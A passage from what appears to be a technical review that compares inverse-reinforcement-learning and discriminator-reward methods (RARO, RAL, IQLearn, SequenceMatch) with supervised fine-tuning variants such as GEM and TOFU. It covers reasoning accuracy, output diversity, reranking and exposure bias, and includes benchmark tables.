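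The DeepMath results support the same conclusion. At 3 and 7 billion parameters, SFT scored slightly below the starting model, probably because training on answers alone had taught these larger models to stop writing out their reasoning.

RL-Logit is the best control for this problem, since its model also reasons before answering. Its basic reward is log π(y|x,z), and the average of that reward over sampled reasoning is a lower bound on log π(y|x). RL-Logit therefore optimizes roughly the same objective as SFT, but with reasoning. On DeepMath, it accounts for 36% to 46% of RARO's lead over SFT. RARO still beats RL-Logit by 3.6 points with the smallest model, 6.0 with the middle one and 8.2 with the largest. If we treat the scores as independent, the first gap is only about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. The other two are about 2.2 and 2.9 standard errors, large enough to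 count as evidence for the discriminator.

On Countdown, reasoning helped very little without a good reward. RL-Logit stayed at 2.2%, presumably because the starting model almost never found a solution and its reasoning did little to make the right answer more likely. RARO recovered 94% of the improvement that RLVR achieved. The model trained with RARO tries a combination, checks whether the result is too high or too low, and tries another.

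Countdown is also the task on which a discriminator can most easily act as a verifier. An expression that makes 24 is hard to find but can be checked with a few sums, which RARO's discriminator can write out before giving its verdict. On DeepMath, RARO recovered only 55% to 60% of RLVR's improvement.

That shortfall is surprising because the discriminator's input always includes the correct answer. If the two answers match, the discriminator should declare a tie, and if they differ, the model's answer is wrong. But the input doesn't show which answer came from the demonstration, and a tie is also the best choice when the discriminator can't identify it. In the 1.5-billion-parameter experiments, the discriminator settled on ties about 70% of the time, although the model solved only about 40% of the test problems. If accuracy was similar during training, many wrong answers must have received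 the same 0.6 as right ones.

A developer would do better to compare the model's answer with the reference directly, as the RLVR baseline does. Another missing control is to sample reasoning from the model, keep the responses whose answers match the demonstration, and run SFT on them. This needs no discriminator and hardly any new infrastructure. Rationalization is similar, except that the model sees the answer before it writes the explanation.

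### RAL and the size of the discriminator

Bou and colleagues make the boldest claim, that a reward learned from reference answers alone can match RLVR. They trained Qwen3 models, which can already reason before answering, on three tasks with checkable answers. The first was multiplying two four-digit numbers. The second, Countdown-Code, is Countdown with the answer written into a small Python program. In the third, the model reads a SMILES string, a line of text that describes a molecule's structure, and gives the molecular formula.

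| Task | Trained model | SFT | RLVR | RAL, discriminator of the same size | RAL, larger discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.6B | 0.5 | 93.8 | 86.1 | 94.9 (4B) |
| Countdown-Code | 1.7B | 44.9 | 85.8 | 71.8 | 87.8 (32B) |
| Molecular formula | 8B | 94.5 | 67.9 | 77.3 | 81.6 (32B) |

The SFT scores are a poor baseline for judging the value of the learned reward. Bou and colleagues switched reasoning off when they tested the SFT models and allowed at most 128 tokens for multiplication and molecular formulas, or 1,024 for Countdown-Code. During RAL training, the limit was between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens. The score of 0.5% on multiplication means that a very small model can't multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the steps. It could easily have scored higher with the digits and carries written out, whatever the training method.

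Molecular formulas were the exception. SFT beat RAL by 12.9 points on this task, where a model can apparently learn to count atoms without writing out its steps. SFT lost badly on tasks that needed written working. This pattern would be expected if the difference came mostly from reasoning at test time.

The comparison with RLVR is much better because both models reason. RAL's small leads on multiplication and Countdown-Code are within the margin of error, so it is fair to say that RAL matches RLVR on those tasks. On molecular formulas, RAL's lead of 13.7 points is too large to be sampling error. Bou and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: when all eight sampled answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from RLVR, but RAL's discriminator can still score a formula that is off by one atom higher than one that is off by ten.

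That comparison is weaker because RAL trained for longer than the baselines and each run's reported score is its best on the test questions, which gave the longer runs more chances at a lucky score. Partial credit also doesn't require a discriminator. Each molecule has one correct formula, so a program could compare an answer's atom counts with the reference answer's and reward answers that come close.

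The discriminator's instructions also contain information that the examples don't. The multiplication prompt describes the reference as the exact product, and the Countdown-Code prompt lists the rules of the game. A 32-billion-parameter model that knows arithmetic and has been told the rules may need little training to recognize a wrong answer. Larger discriminators worked better on all three tasks, which is consistent with their supplying knowledge that the trained model lacks. Running the same discriminator with the same prompt, but without training it on reference answers, would show how much of the reward came from the references.

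### Writing tasks without a correct answer

Poems and research abstracts are a better test of inferred rewards than maths, because no simple answer check can replace the discriminator. At 7 billion parameters, GPT-5 preferred RARO's poems to the published ones 25.0% of the time, against 5.9% for SFT. GPT-5 had no part in RARO's reward, so this is reasonably independent evidence of a real improvement. But the RARO model planned its poems and the SFT model did not, so the comparison combines the effect of planning with that of the training method. The plans list the themes and style that the prompt asks for, and GPT-5 judged the poems partly on how well they followed the prompt.

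RL-Logit doesn't separate the two effects here. To keep training stable, Cai and colleagues gave the same minimum log-probability reward to every attempt for which log π(y|x,z) was below −10. A 100-token poem exceeds that threshold only if the model gives its tokens an average probability of more than 90%, so almost every attempt would have received the minimum reward. The second version of RL-Logit avoids this problem by averaging over tokens, but it did little better than the starting model.

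Iterative DPO, which doesn't depend on learning to reason, did well at one model size, 3 billion parameters. GPT-5 gave its poems 69.8 out of 100 on an absolute scale, close to RARO's 71.9, but in direct comparisons RARO's poems beat the published ones 17.2% of the time and DPO's only 6.6%. DPO was also erratic, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score falling from 48.6 to 10.3 between the first and second rounds.

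Bou and colleagues used a 235-billion-parameter discriminator to train a 32-billion-parameter model to write abstracts for US National Institutes of Health grant proposals, given only the title. Evaluators saw a real abstract beside a generated one and had to pick the generated one, so an evaluator who couldn't tell the difference would be fooled half the time. RAL's abstracts fooled a group of five language models 35% of the time, compared with 4% for SFT's. RAL's abstracts fooled people who had or were studying for a biomedical PhD 55% of the time.

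The human result is less impressive compared with the untrained model's 44%. RAL's 95% interval is about 46% to 64%, and the untrained model's score also has a margin of error. Bou and colleagues did not report a human score for SFT.

These tests measure how convincing the abstracts are, which is what the discriminator rewarded. Being convincing is a legitimate goal for imitation, but it isn't the same as good science. The model received no experimental results, so it invented the preliminary findings in its later abstracts.

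### Reranking with the learned reward

A developer can also use the learned reward to choose among sampled answers, as in Inverse-RLignment. This takes many times as much computation per question as generating a single answer, and any gain comes from the selection procedure rather than the trained model.

Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question and found that choosing by learned reward beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain was 17.4 points, from 38.4% to 55.7%, for the dense version of R-AIRL, which had done so badly on GSM8K. The sparse version solved 85.8% of questions with a single answer, and reranking added only 3.0 points. These results show why gains from reranking need to be considered separately from gains from training.

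The same method also works for SFT models. Discriminators trained with other base models raised the GSM8K accuracy of the Qwen2.5-7B SFT model by 7.7 to 13.0 points. The largest gain would take its score from 70.1% to about 83%, not far below R-AIRL's single-answer score. Majority voting, which returns the most common answer and needs no reward, also improved with more samples. Combining majority voting with the learned reward gave the best results.

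Cai and colleagues used RARO's discriminator to run a knockout tournament among 16 answers. Accuracy rose from 54.4% to 75.0% on Countdown, and from 57.8% to 68.4% on DeepMath with the 7-billion-parameter model. The rationalization baseline gained almost as much on DeepMath, from 48.6% to 58.4%, while SFT did not improve. It is unclear how these figures compare with RLVR's, because Cai and colleagues describe RLVR's selection procedure on DeepMath as the same tournament in one place and as a choice made using the correct answers in another.

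On poetry, the 7-billion-parameter model won 25.0% of its comparisons with or without the tournament.

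## Does the diversity gain survive stronger supervised baselines?

T5 models trained with offline IQLearn produced more varied text than those trained with SFT, without losing quality. But the strongest supervised baseline in that comparison was SFT with an entropy bonus, which garbles text when the bonus is large enough to noticeably increase variety. Other researchers have designed supervised losses to preserve variety, using only fixed demonstrations and about as much training time as SFT. If these losses preserve as much variety as IQLearn, a developer who wants varied answers doesn't need to infer a reward.

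### How SFT narrows a model's answers

A fine-tuning dataset usually has one answer per prompt, even when many would be acceptable. Each SFT step raises the demonstrated token's logit in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is its current probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "I like coffee". Training on this sentence also makes "tea" less likely, although nothing in the data suggests that "tea" is wrong. The steps shrink as *p* rises but never reach zero, so with enough passes nearly all the probability ends up on the demonstrated answer.

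Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how SFT affects diversity in six open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 machine-written instructions and answers, then sampled ten answers to each test prompt. After SFT, average Self-BLEU (higher means less diverse) rose from 16 to 44 on short everyday questions and from 14 to 23 on story endings. They attribute the loss of diversity to the model forgetting alternatives it learned in pretraining and neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data.

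The size of the effect depends on the setup. With Llama-3.1-8B and a different dataset, Li and colleagues found that SFT raised Self-BLEU by only 2.5 points. Their pretrained model had five worked examples in its prompt, which may already have narrowed its answers.

An IRL objective can keep probability from concentrating on the demonstrated answers by limiting the reward for each demonstration. In the IRFT paper's three-answer example, capping the reward left 21% of the probability on answers that nobody had demonstrated. IQLearn's squared penalty also discourages large implicit rewards, though its effect on the probabilities may be indirect. But a supervised loss can also leave some probability on undemonstrated answers.

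### GEM and its hidden temperature

Li and colleagues call their loss GEM, for game-theoretic entropy maximization. It has two players, the model π and an auxiliary distribution *q* over the next token:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data},\ \tilde a\sim q}\big[\log\pi(\tilde a\mid s)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big],\qquad q=\arg\max_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a\sim q}\big[\log\pi(\tilde a\mid s)\big]+\beta H(q).$$

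The second problem has an exact solution, in which *q* is proportional to π^(1/β). At the paper's setting of β = 0.7, *q* is a sharpened copy of the model's own distribution, so GEM needs no second network and no sampling. The update is the same as in SFT, except that *q* instead of π determines how far each logit moves.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the third is the demonstrated one. SFT lowers the logit of the most likely token by 0.40 and that of the least likely by 0.10, while GEM lowers them by 0.46 and 0.06. Unlikely alternatives therefore keep more of their probability under GEM. GEM's updates also shrink sooner once the demonstrated token is ahead. If that token has 90% and one other token has 10%, GEM lowers the other token's logit by 0.04, compared with 0.10 for SFT.

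Li and colleagues link the game to distribution matching by proving that its equilibrium minimizes the reverse KL divergence from the data distribution, minus an entropy bonus with weight 1/β − 1 (0.43 here, with β = 0.7). The equilibrium model is proportional to the data distribution raised to the power β, which is the data distribution at a temperature of 1/β, or about 1.43.

Klypa and Cherednichenko show that the connection is also exact during training, where GEM's gradient is identical to that of SFT applied to logits divided by β. GEM therefore fits a sharpened version of the model to the data, while the user samples from the unsharpened version. If both methods reached their optimum, a GEM model at temperature *T* would behave like an SFT model at temperature *T*/β. Real fine-tuning stops well before the optimum, so GEM can produce a different model. When each prompt has one answer,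 GEM training has to stop early to be useful, because its loss, like SFT's, is lowest when all the probability is on that answer.

Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on about 61,000 answers from UltraFeedback. They tested it on AlpacaEval, HumanEval (164 short Python problems) and GSM8K.

| Measure | SFT | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, one answer | 24.5 | 24.9 |
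| AlpacaEval win rate, best of 32 | 47.3 | 50.4 |
| HumanEval, one answer | 32.7 | 32.6 |
| HumanEval, pass@100 | 75.5 | 82.5 |
| GSM8K, most likely token at each step | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| GSM8K, majority vote of 16 | 67.3 | 69.5 |
| GSM8K, pass@16 | 88.8 | 91.1 |

The gains from repeated sampling look useful, and single answers got no worse. But Li and colleagues sampled both models at a temperature of 0.6 and did not test a range of temperatures. By the equivalence above, GEM at 0.6 should be compared with SFT at about 0.86. They argue that raising SFT's temperature would add nonsense, whereas GEM preserves sensible alternatives. The unchanged single-answer scores partly support this. However, they discarded the least likely tokens before sampling, so a modest rise in temperature might have done little harm to SFT's answers.

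GEM leads by 1.6 points on GSM8K when the model always picks its most likely token. Temperature can't explain that gain, but it is short of the roughly 2.7 points needed for significance. GEM also caused less forgetting, with an average loss of 0.3 points on six general benchmarks compared with 1.5 for SFT. That may be because GEM changed the model's parameters less, which SFT with a lower learning rate would also do.

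GEM is clearly a better baseline than the entropy bonus. Li and colleagues show an answer about Atlantis in which a model trained with the bonus inserts stray code and foreign words into otherwise normal sentences. They attribute this to the bonus's gradient, which they say grows without limit for very unlikely tokens, but Klypa and Cherednichenko point out that the gradient on the logits, which training uses, shrinks to zero.

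Both are partly right, because the entropy bonus can raise a wrong token's logit while the SFT loss lowers it, and either effect can be larger. The bonus outweighs the loss when the token's probability is below e^(−1/λ − *H*), where λ is the bonus's weight and *H* is the current entropy. At λ = 0.1 and near-zero entropy, that threshold is about 1 in 22,000. Llama's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so small increases across many of them add up, as they did on T5. GEM never raises the logit of an undemonstrated token.

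### Is GEM itself inverse reinforcement learning?

If GEM counts as IRL, its results are evidence for IRL, and it can no longer serve as the best-known supervised baseline. The mathematical case for counting it as IRL is good. If log π is treated as a reward, the auxiliary distribution *q* is the best policy under that reward with an entropy bonus, and the update to π raises the reward of demonstrated tokens relative to those from *q*. This is maximum-entropy IRL applied to one token at a time. Unusually, GEM discards the policy *q* and keeps the reward, which it uses to generate text.

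Li and colleagues describe their framework as closer to GAIL than to behaviour cloning. They distinguish it from maximum-entropy IRL because they want a generator that produces diverse outputs, rather than the reward itself.

It makes more sense to classify these methods by the information they use in training than by how they were derived, since the Monash researchers derived plain SFT from the IQLearn objective too. IQLearn's penalty links each token to the value of the next state, and SPIN and GAIL learn from whole answers that the model wrote. GEM does neither, since it restarts from a correct prefix at every token and its loss is SFT with the logits divided by 0.7. An ordinary SFT program can run GEM with one line changed, so it is best treated as a supervised baseline.

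Li and colleagues tried a version that samples complete answers, as SPIN does, but when they started from the pretrained model, training failed after 80 steps. The pretrained model tends to repeat itself without finishing, and lowering the probability of such text teaches it little about what to write instead. Contrastive methods usually avoid this problem by starting from an SFT checkpoint.

### When a higher temperature can't restore variety

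GEM's equivalence to a temperature change suggests a cheap alternative, which is to train with SFT and sample at a higher temperature. That can fail because heating also favors senseless tokens, and Verine and colleagues work out when it does. They prove that, up to a constant factor, recall at temperature *T* cannot exceed

$$\frac{N}{V^{L}}\,e^{ZL/T},$$

where *N* is the number of acceptable sequences of length *L*, *V* is the vocabulary size and *Z* is the largest gap between two logits. As *T* grows, the exponential approaches 1 and the limit falls to the acceptable share of all possible sequences, which is practically zero.

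That limit matters only at extreme temperatures, so they also analyse a simplified model that favours some acceptable tokens over others at one position and puts a little probability on unacceptable tokens at another. Raising the temperature reduces the imbalance at the first position but increases the probability of an unacceptable token at the second. Suppose 20 tokens out of 100,000 are acceptable and, at a temperature of 1, the model spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the rest. By their formula, that 1% grows to 44% at a temperature of 1.5 and 88% at 2. If the initial imbalance is bad enough, recall rises at first as the temperature increases, then falls.

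Experiments support this. On a small multiplication task, recall rose with temperature and then dropped to zero. On story writing and programming contests, recall hardly rose before it fell. In real models, the leaked probability is less even than in the example, and cutting off the least likely tokens before sampling removes part of it. A practical SFT baseline should therefore combine a higher temperature with such a cutoff.

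Verine and colleagues conclude that a developer should train for recall and then lower the temperature if the text is too loose. They propose three losses, each a reweighted form of SFT:

- TruncR trains only on the demonstrations that the model finds least likely.
- c-Div multiplies each token's loss by π^(1−α). With α = 1.4, a token that the model gives 1% counts about six times as much as in SFT.
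- λ-PR skips tokens that the model already predicts confidently and gives less weight to those it finds very unlikely.

The best result came from λ-PR on Olmo-1B, a small open model trained to write stories. Recall rose from 8.9 to 12.6 while precision stayed at about 81. Larger models lost more precision. On Llama-3.2-3B, recall rose from 8.1 to 19.0 and precision fell from 77.4 to 59.9. On an Alpaca-trained Llama-3.1-8B, recall rose from 4.4 to 26.9 and precision fell from 83.3 to 57.1. Unlike the GEM experiments, these included temperature sweeps. For Olmo-1B's stories, the new losses reached higher recall at the same precision than SFT did at any temperature tested. Verine and colleagues acknowledge that their losses can be less stable than SFT.

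### TOFU and a comparison on six models

Klypa and Cherednichenko's own loss, TOFU (for "tempered focal"), combines GEM with focal loss, an older method from computer vision. Focal loss multiplies the SFT loss by (1 − *p*)^γ, so training concentrates on tokens the model predicts badly. With γ = 3, a demonstrated token that already has a 90% probability gets about 0.4% of its SFT gradient, and one at 10% gets about 1.3 times its SFT gradient. Once the model has learned a token, training therefore nearly stops raising that token's probability. TOFU applies the same weights to GEM's gradient, with β = 0.8.

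The averages below are for the six models trained on Alpaca. A language model scored quality from 0 to 5, and lower Self-BLEU means more variety.

| Training | Stories, Self-BLEU | Stories, quality | Short prompts, Self-BLEU | Short prompts, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.9 | 3.4 | 16.1 | 3.6 |
| SFT | 23.4 | 4.6 | 43.6 | 4.1 |
| Focal loss | 15.7 | 4.5 | 27.8 | 4.0 |
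| GEM | 13.2 | 4.4 | 25.9 | 4.0 |
| TOFU | 12.0 | 4.4 | 20.9 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

Supervised losses can undo much of the narrowing with a small drop in judged quality. TOFU had the lowest Self-BLEU of the usable methods on every model and both tasks, and the methods ranked similarly after training on UltraFeedback. TOFU had one advantage over GEM, because the researchers tuned TOFU's settings on one of the six models but took GEM's from its original paper.

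Self-BLEU means little by itself, as the λ-PR row shows. The model trained with that loss gave by far the most varied answers because many of them were bad, and it was also less accurate on factual questions. GEM, focal loss and TOFU scored about as well as SFT on those questions.

This comparison sampled every model at temperature 1, but the natural baseline for GEM is SFT at temperature 1.43, and for TOFU it is SFT at roughly 1.25. SFT has the highest quality and the least variety in the table, as expected if the methods lay on a single quality-diversity front. The quality gaps are small enough that SFT at a higher temperature might do worse than GEM or TOFU, but the table has no results for SFT at higher temperatures.

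### The missing comparison with IRL

None of these three papers tests IQLearn, SPIN or GAIL alongside its own loss, and the DeepMind experiments compare IQLearn only with plain SFT and the entropy bonus. The results can't be combined across papers because the models, data and measures all differ.

The method closest to IRL here is GOLD ("generation by off-policy learning from demonstrations"), which Verine and colleagues included as a baseline. It applies reinforcement learning to fixed examples. The version they ran multiplies each token's SFT loss by the square root of its probability, which favors tokens that the model already finds likely. On Olmo-1B's stories, precision rose to 99.3 and recall fell from 8.9 to 0.2. Learning from demonstrations by reinforcement learning therefore does not in itself protect diversity, because the effect depends on which tokens the method emphasizes.

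Like the results for GEM, focal loss and TOFU, IQLearn's diversity result therefore shows that a developer can do better than plain SFT, but it doesn't show that inferring a reward is necessary. Running GEM and focal loss on the same T5 models and tasks would take little compute, and running SFT at several temperatures with a cutoff would take even less. Until someone makes these comparisons, GEM is the more sensible first choice for variety, because it is simpler than IQLearn and has results on models of up to 70 billion parameters.

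### Is the extra variety useful?

Lower Self-BLEU is useful only if it improves results on some task. GEM's seven-point gain in pass@100 on HumanEval, a little over two standard errors, is the clearest example. Li and colleagues also report that GEM needed about half as many samples as SFT to reach the same score.

The best-of-32 result on AlpacaEval is weaker evidence because the same reward model selected the best of each model's 32 answers and produced the scores used to calculate the win rate against GPT-4. The 3.1-point gain shows only that GEM's samples included answers that this reward model scored higher.

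Klypa and Cherednichenko trained three specialized models on 100,000 worked solutions to maths problems. The table gives pass@16, with the average accuracy of a single sample in brackets.

| Test | Model | SFT | GEM | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 78.4 (53.9) | 78.4 (53.4) | 80.6 (50.3) |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 84.8 (54.2) | 83.2 (59.0) | 86.0 (53.8) |
| MATH500 | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 71.4 (32.7) | 72.2 (36.4) | 72.6 (33.0) |
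| MinervaMath | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.3 (12.1) | 31.3 (12.4) | 33.5 (10.7) |
| MinervaMath | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30.9 (15.1) | 34.9 (15.1) | 38.6 (14.7) |
| MinervaMath | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 34.2 (12.5) | 35.3 (12.5) | 39.3 (12.0) |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 79.2 (54.5) | 73.2 (55.5) | 80.6 (51.8) |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 81.7 (60.1) | 76.2 (61.5) | 88.0 (46.8) |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 76.0 (48.0) | 72.4 (51.2) | 79.0 (47.5) |

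TOFU had the highest pass@16 in all nine rows, but only about three of its leads over SFT are individually significant. Its single-sample accuracy was below SFT's in eight rows. Klypa and Cherednichenko describe average success as stagnant or slightly lower, but it fell by 13.3 points for the larger Qwen model on GSM8K. On the same test, GEM had higher single-sample accuracy than SFT, but its pass@16 was 3.6 to 6.0 points lower. This conflicts with the gain Li and colleagues found on GSM8K, so GEM's benefit depends on the model or the settings.

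Different temperatures also complicate these results. SFT used 1.0, while the other two used 0.3 because their scores varied too much between runs at 1.0. This could favor either side, since a lower temperature reduces mistakes in long solutions but also reduces variety. The scoring also counted correct answers in the wrong format as wrong, so some of the pass@16 gain may come from varied formatting.

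Verine and colleagues' programming results on MathQA-Python, a set of simple Python exercises, are less encouraging than they first appear. They define recall as pass@100 minus pass@1 (single-sample accuracy), so recall can rise just because pass@1 falls. Adding pass@1 to recall gives pass@100.

| Loss | Olmo-1B, pass@1 | Olmo-1B, pass@100 | Llama-3.1-8B, pass@1 | Llama-3.1-8B, pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
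| SFT | 42.0 | 78.6 | 8.8 | 47.8 |
| TruncR | 29.8 | 73.1 | – | – |
| c-Div | 30.1 | 76.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| λ-PR | 6.4 | 54.5 | 8.3 | 50.4 |

On Olmo-1B, models trained with each of the three losses had higher "recall" than SFT but solved fewer problems in 100 tries (pass@100). On Llama, c-Div and λ-PR raised pass@100 by 2.6 to 3.8 points over SFT, with almost no loss of accuracy on single answers. Verine and colleagues also used temperature to match SFT with the other losses. When SFT was sampled at temperature 1.6, where its recall on Olmo-1B was highest, c-Div scored slightly higher on both measures. But SFT at temperature 1 still had the higher pass@100.

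In creative writing, variety can be the goal in itself. On NoveltyBench, which counts how many of a model's ten answers differ in meaning, TOFU beat SFT, focal loss and GEM on all six models. Usefulness scores were similar for all the methods, but they varied so much between prompts that a moderate loss could go undetected. These answers were limited to 64 tokens. Tests on stories and short prompts with limits of 256 and 512 tokens gave the same ranking on Self-BLEU, but no human judged the writing.

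None of the three papers reports results from reinforcement learning after training with its new loss, although all the work on GEM and TOFU cites reinforcement learning as a main reason to want variety. Li and colleagues leave the question to a separate blog post, and Klypa and Cherednichenko call it open. In the earlier comparison of modified SFT losses, leads often vanished after reinforcement learning, which is a reason for caution. TOFU's larger Qwen model solved more GSM8K problems at least once in 16 tries than the SFT model did, and its average accuracy was lower, so more prompts would give GRPO the mixture of right and wrong answers it learns from. But the TOFU model would start 13 points behind, and the extra signal would have to make up that deficit before TOFU came out ahead.

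## Does it reduce exposure bias?

Training a model on its own answers is supposed to reduce exposure bias by giving it practice at continuing after its own mistakes. But most of the evidence is better final scores, which can have other causes.

### The compounding-error argument

Suppose a model has the same chance ε of making a mistake at every token. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens contains at least one mistake is

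$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If a model gets each token wrong independently with probability ε = 0.001, the chance of at least one mistake is 39% in a 500-token answer and 86% in a 2,000-token answer. If one mistake ruins an answer, these are also the failure rates.

This calculation assumes that the error rate is the same after a mistake as before it, so it leaves out exposure bias, the claim that one mistake makes the next more likely. A model trained on its own answers would also have a 39% failure rate if its error rate were 0.001. At that rate, a 500-token answer contains 0.5 wrong tokens on average without exposure bias, and 107 in the worst case, where every token after the first mistake is also wrong. Doubling the length raises these averages to 1 and 368.

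The most doubtful assumption is that the model never recovers from an error. If it recovered within about ten tokens, a 500-token answer would contain roughly 5 wrong tokens, and that number would grow only in proportion to length. A model can't recover from a wrong digit in its final answer, but one that reasons in writing can correct a bad step, as the RARO model does when it tries and rejects combinations in Countdown.

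### Measuring it on the model's own prefixes

To measure exposure bias directly, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, compared a model with an "oracle", a stand-in for the ideal writer. The error at each position is the KL divergence between the oracle's next-token probabilities and the model's. Let ε̄ be the average error per token on prefixes from the oracle's text, and *Rₙ* the total error over *n* tokens when the model continues its own text. The excess error is

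$$\frac{R_n-n\bar\varepsilon}{n\bar\varepsilon}\times 100\%.$$

A model with no exposure bias scores zero, because its errors are no larger on its own prefixes than on the oracle's.

The model was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and the oracle was GPT-2 after fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles. The model continued 20,000 excerpts of 50 tokens each from those articles, up to a maximum length of 512 tokens. The table also gives the share of repeated four-token runs in the output.

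| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token at each step | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search | 70% | 81% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |

Errors did accumulate, and Arora and colleagues describe their growth with text length as nearly quadratic, as in the worst case, but the total error was far smaller. For a 500-token text, an excess of 25% to 70% makes the total roughly 620 to 850 times the average error per token, compared with 500 times if errors did not accumulate and 250,000 times under the classical worst-case bound.

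Even the measured excess may be too high, because the oracle is also a language model trained on human text. GPT-2's repetitive output differs as much from the oracle's training text as from GPT-2's own, so some of the disagreement between the two models may come from the oracle's errors.

The experiment compares ways of decoding from one model, so it doesn't test whether any training method reduces exposure bias, but it also shows that the measure depends on temperature. An IRL model with flatter probabilities than the SFT model might have less excess error for that reason alone, so comparing the two would require a temperature sweep.

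A better final score is even less informative, because it combines the error on good prefixes with any accumulation. Suppose an SFT model has an average error of 0.010 per token on good prefixes, and accumulation adds 40%. Over 500 tokens, its total error is 7. An IRL model with an average error of 0.008 and an excess of 50% has a total of 6, so it writes better text even though its exposure bias is worse. The excess alone can also mislead, since a model that is equally bad on every prefix has no excess error. A fair comparison has to report both the error on good prefixes and the excess.

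Researchers had already proposed reinforcement learning, GANs and imitation learning to reduce exposure bias. According to Arora and colleagues, these methods improved task scores, but nobody had shown that reducing exposure bias caused the improvement. They also cite a 2019 study by He and colleagues, which found that language models can recover from bad prefixes on their own.

### SequenceMatch and the backspace

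*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) is the IRL method aimed most directly at compounding errors. It is an online form of IQLearn that replaces the SFT objective and adds a "backspace" action that deletes the previous token.

The objective compares the demonstrations with an equal mixture of demonstrations and the model's own text. For each pair of a prefix and a next token, let *p* be its frequency in the demonstrations and *q* its frequency in the model's text. The χ² divergence from the mixture is then

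$$\sum\frac{(p-q)^2}{2(p+q)}.$$

A pair that never occurs in the demonstrations has *p* = 0 and adds *q*/2, so the objective directly penalizes the model for text unlike the demonstrations. The SFT loss discourages such text only indirectly, because assigning probability to it leaves less for the demonstrations.

Cundy and Ermon argue that KL divergence, which SFT minimizes, is a poor guide to how often a model goes wrong. In their example, which has a single correct sequence of length n and a fixed error rate ε at each step, the KL divergence is −log((1 − ε)ⁿ), the negative logarithm of the chance of finishing without a mistake. A lower KL divergence therefore always means fewer sequences with a mistake. The choice of objective can matter when the model can't fit the data exactly, but this example doesn't demonstrate that.

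The new objective alone also can't train a model to recover from a mistake that leads to text that never occurs in the demonstrations. Every continuation of that text has *p* = 0 as well, so the total penalty is the same whatever the model writes next. Some continuations are better than others only if the model can return to demonstrated text, which the backspace lets it do. If a model noticed and deleted half its mistakes, the 39% failure rate in the earlier calculation would fall to 22%.

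Ordinary demonstrations contain no deletions, so Cundy and Ermon inserted wrong tokens at random positions, each followed by a backspace. The model learned only to delete the wrong tokens, not to produce them. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, using adapters. They also ran plain SFT and SFT on the altered data with the backspace available.

| Task and measure | SFT | SFT with backspace | SequenceMatch |
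|---|---|---|---|
| Web text, MAUVE | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 0.91 ± 0.02 |
| English–French translation, BLEU | 31 ± 2 | 34 ± 2 | 36 ± 4 |
| Multiplication, accuracy | 49 ± 4% | 50 ± 3% | 56 ± 4% |
| Prime factors, accuracy | 4 ± 3% | 6 ± 3% | 8 ± 4% |

MAUVE measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles a set of human ones, and the best score is 1. The last three rows use the higher of two rates of inserted mistakes. SequenceMatch scores highest on every task, but most of the error margins overlap. The clearest gain is on web text, where the models continued 256-token passages for another 256 tokens. But the error margins there are based on only two sets of 1,000 samples and don't include variation between training runs.

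Unlikelihood training, a simpler method that penalizes repetition in the model's own samples, came close on web text, with a score of 0.89 ± 0.02. It needs no inferred reward or backspace, although penalizing repetition would make little sense for arithmetic.

The main arithmetic experiment used 5,000 training questions on addition and subtraction in different number bases, 200 test questions and two seeds. SequenceMatch scored 85% to 90%, higher than both forms of SFT. When the Jensen–Shannon divergence replaced χ², it scored only 60%. Jensen–Shannon is also the divergence behind GAIL, but this trial was brief and used settings chosen for χ², and training was unstable.

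#### Separating the objective from the backspace

SFT with backspace is a useful control because it has the deletion action but not the new objective. On web text it did no better than plain SFT, so adding a backspace isn't enough. On the arithmetic task, its accuracy rose when the inserted mistakes were plausible wrong digits, but not when they were random tokens. The wrong digits probably worked as extra training data.

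No run used the new objective without the backspace. The closest is the arithmetic run with no inserted mistakes, where the model had a backspace but no examples of how to use it. The model's advantage over SFT was small, which suggests that the objective does little without a working backspace.

Even comparing SequenceMatch to SFT with backspace doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because SequenceMatch also trains on the model's own samples. On web text, using these samples and a more complex loss made each training step take over five times as long. Running SequenceMatch offline with backspace would show whether the samples were necessary.

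#### Recovery from planted mistakes

Cundy and Ermon also tested recovery directly, on just the first four arithmetic test questions. They started each solution with random wrong digits and let the best SequenceMatch model continue. The model deleted the wrong digits every time. According to the caption, three of the final answers were correct, but only two of the printed answers are. On 4354 + 33 in base 8, for example, the model deleted the wrong digit but then wrote 4417 instead of 4407.

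In a similar test on web text, the model deleted random tokens at the ends of prompts, except for one that happened to make sense. But deleting a bad token doesn't ensure that the model stays on topic. After removing a stray character from a column about Barack Obama, it continued with an account of a pop concert.

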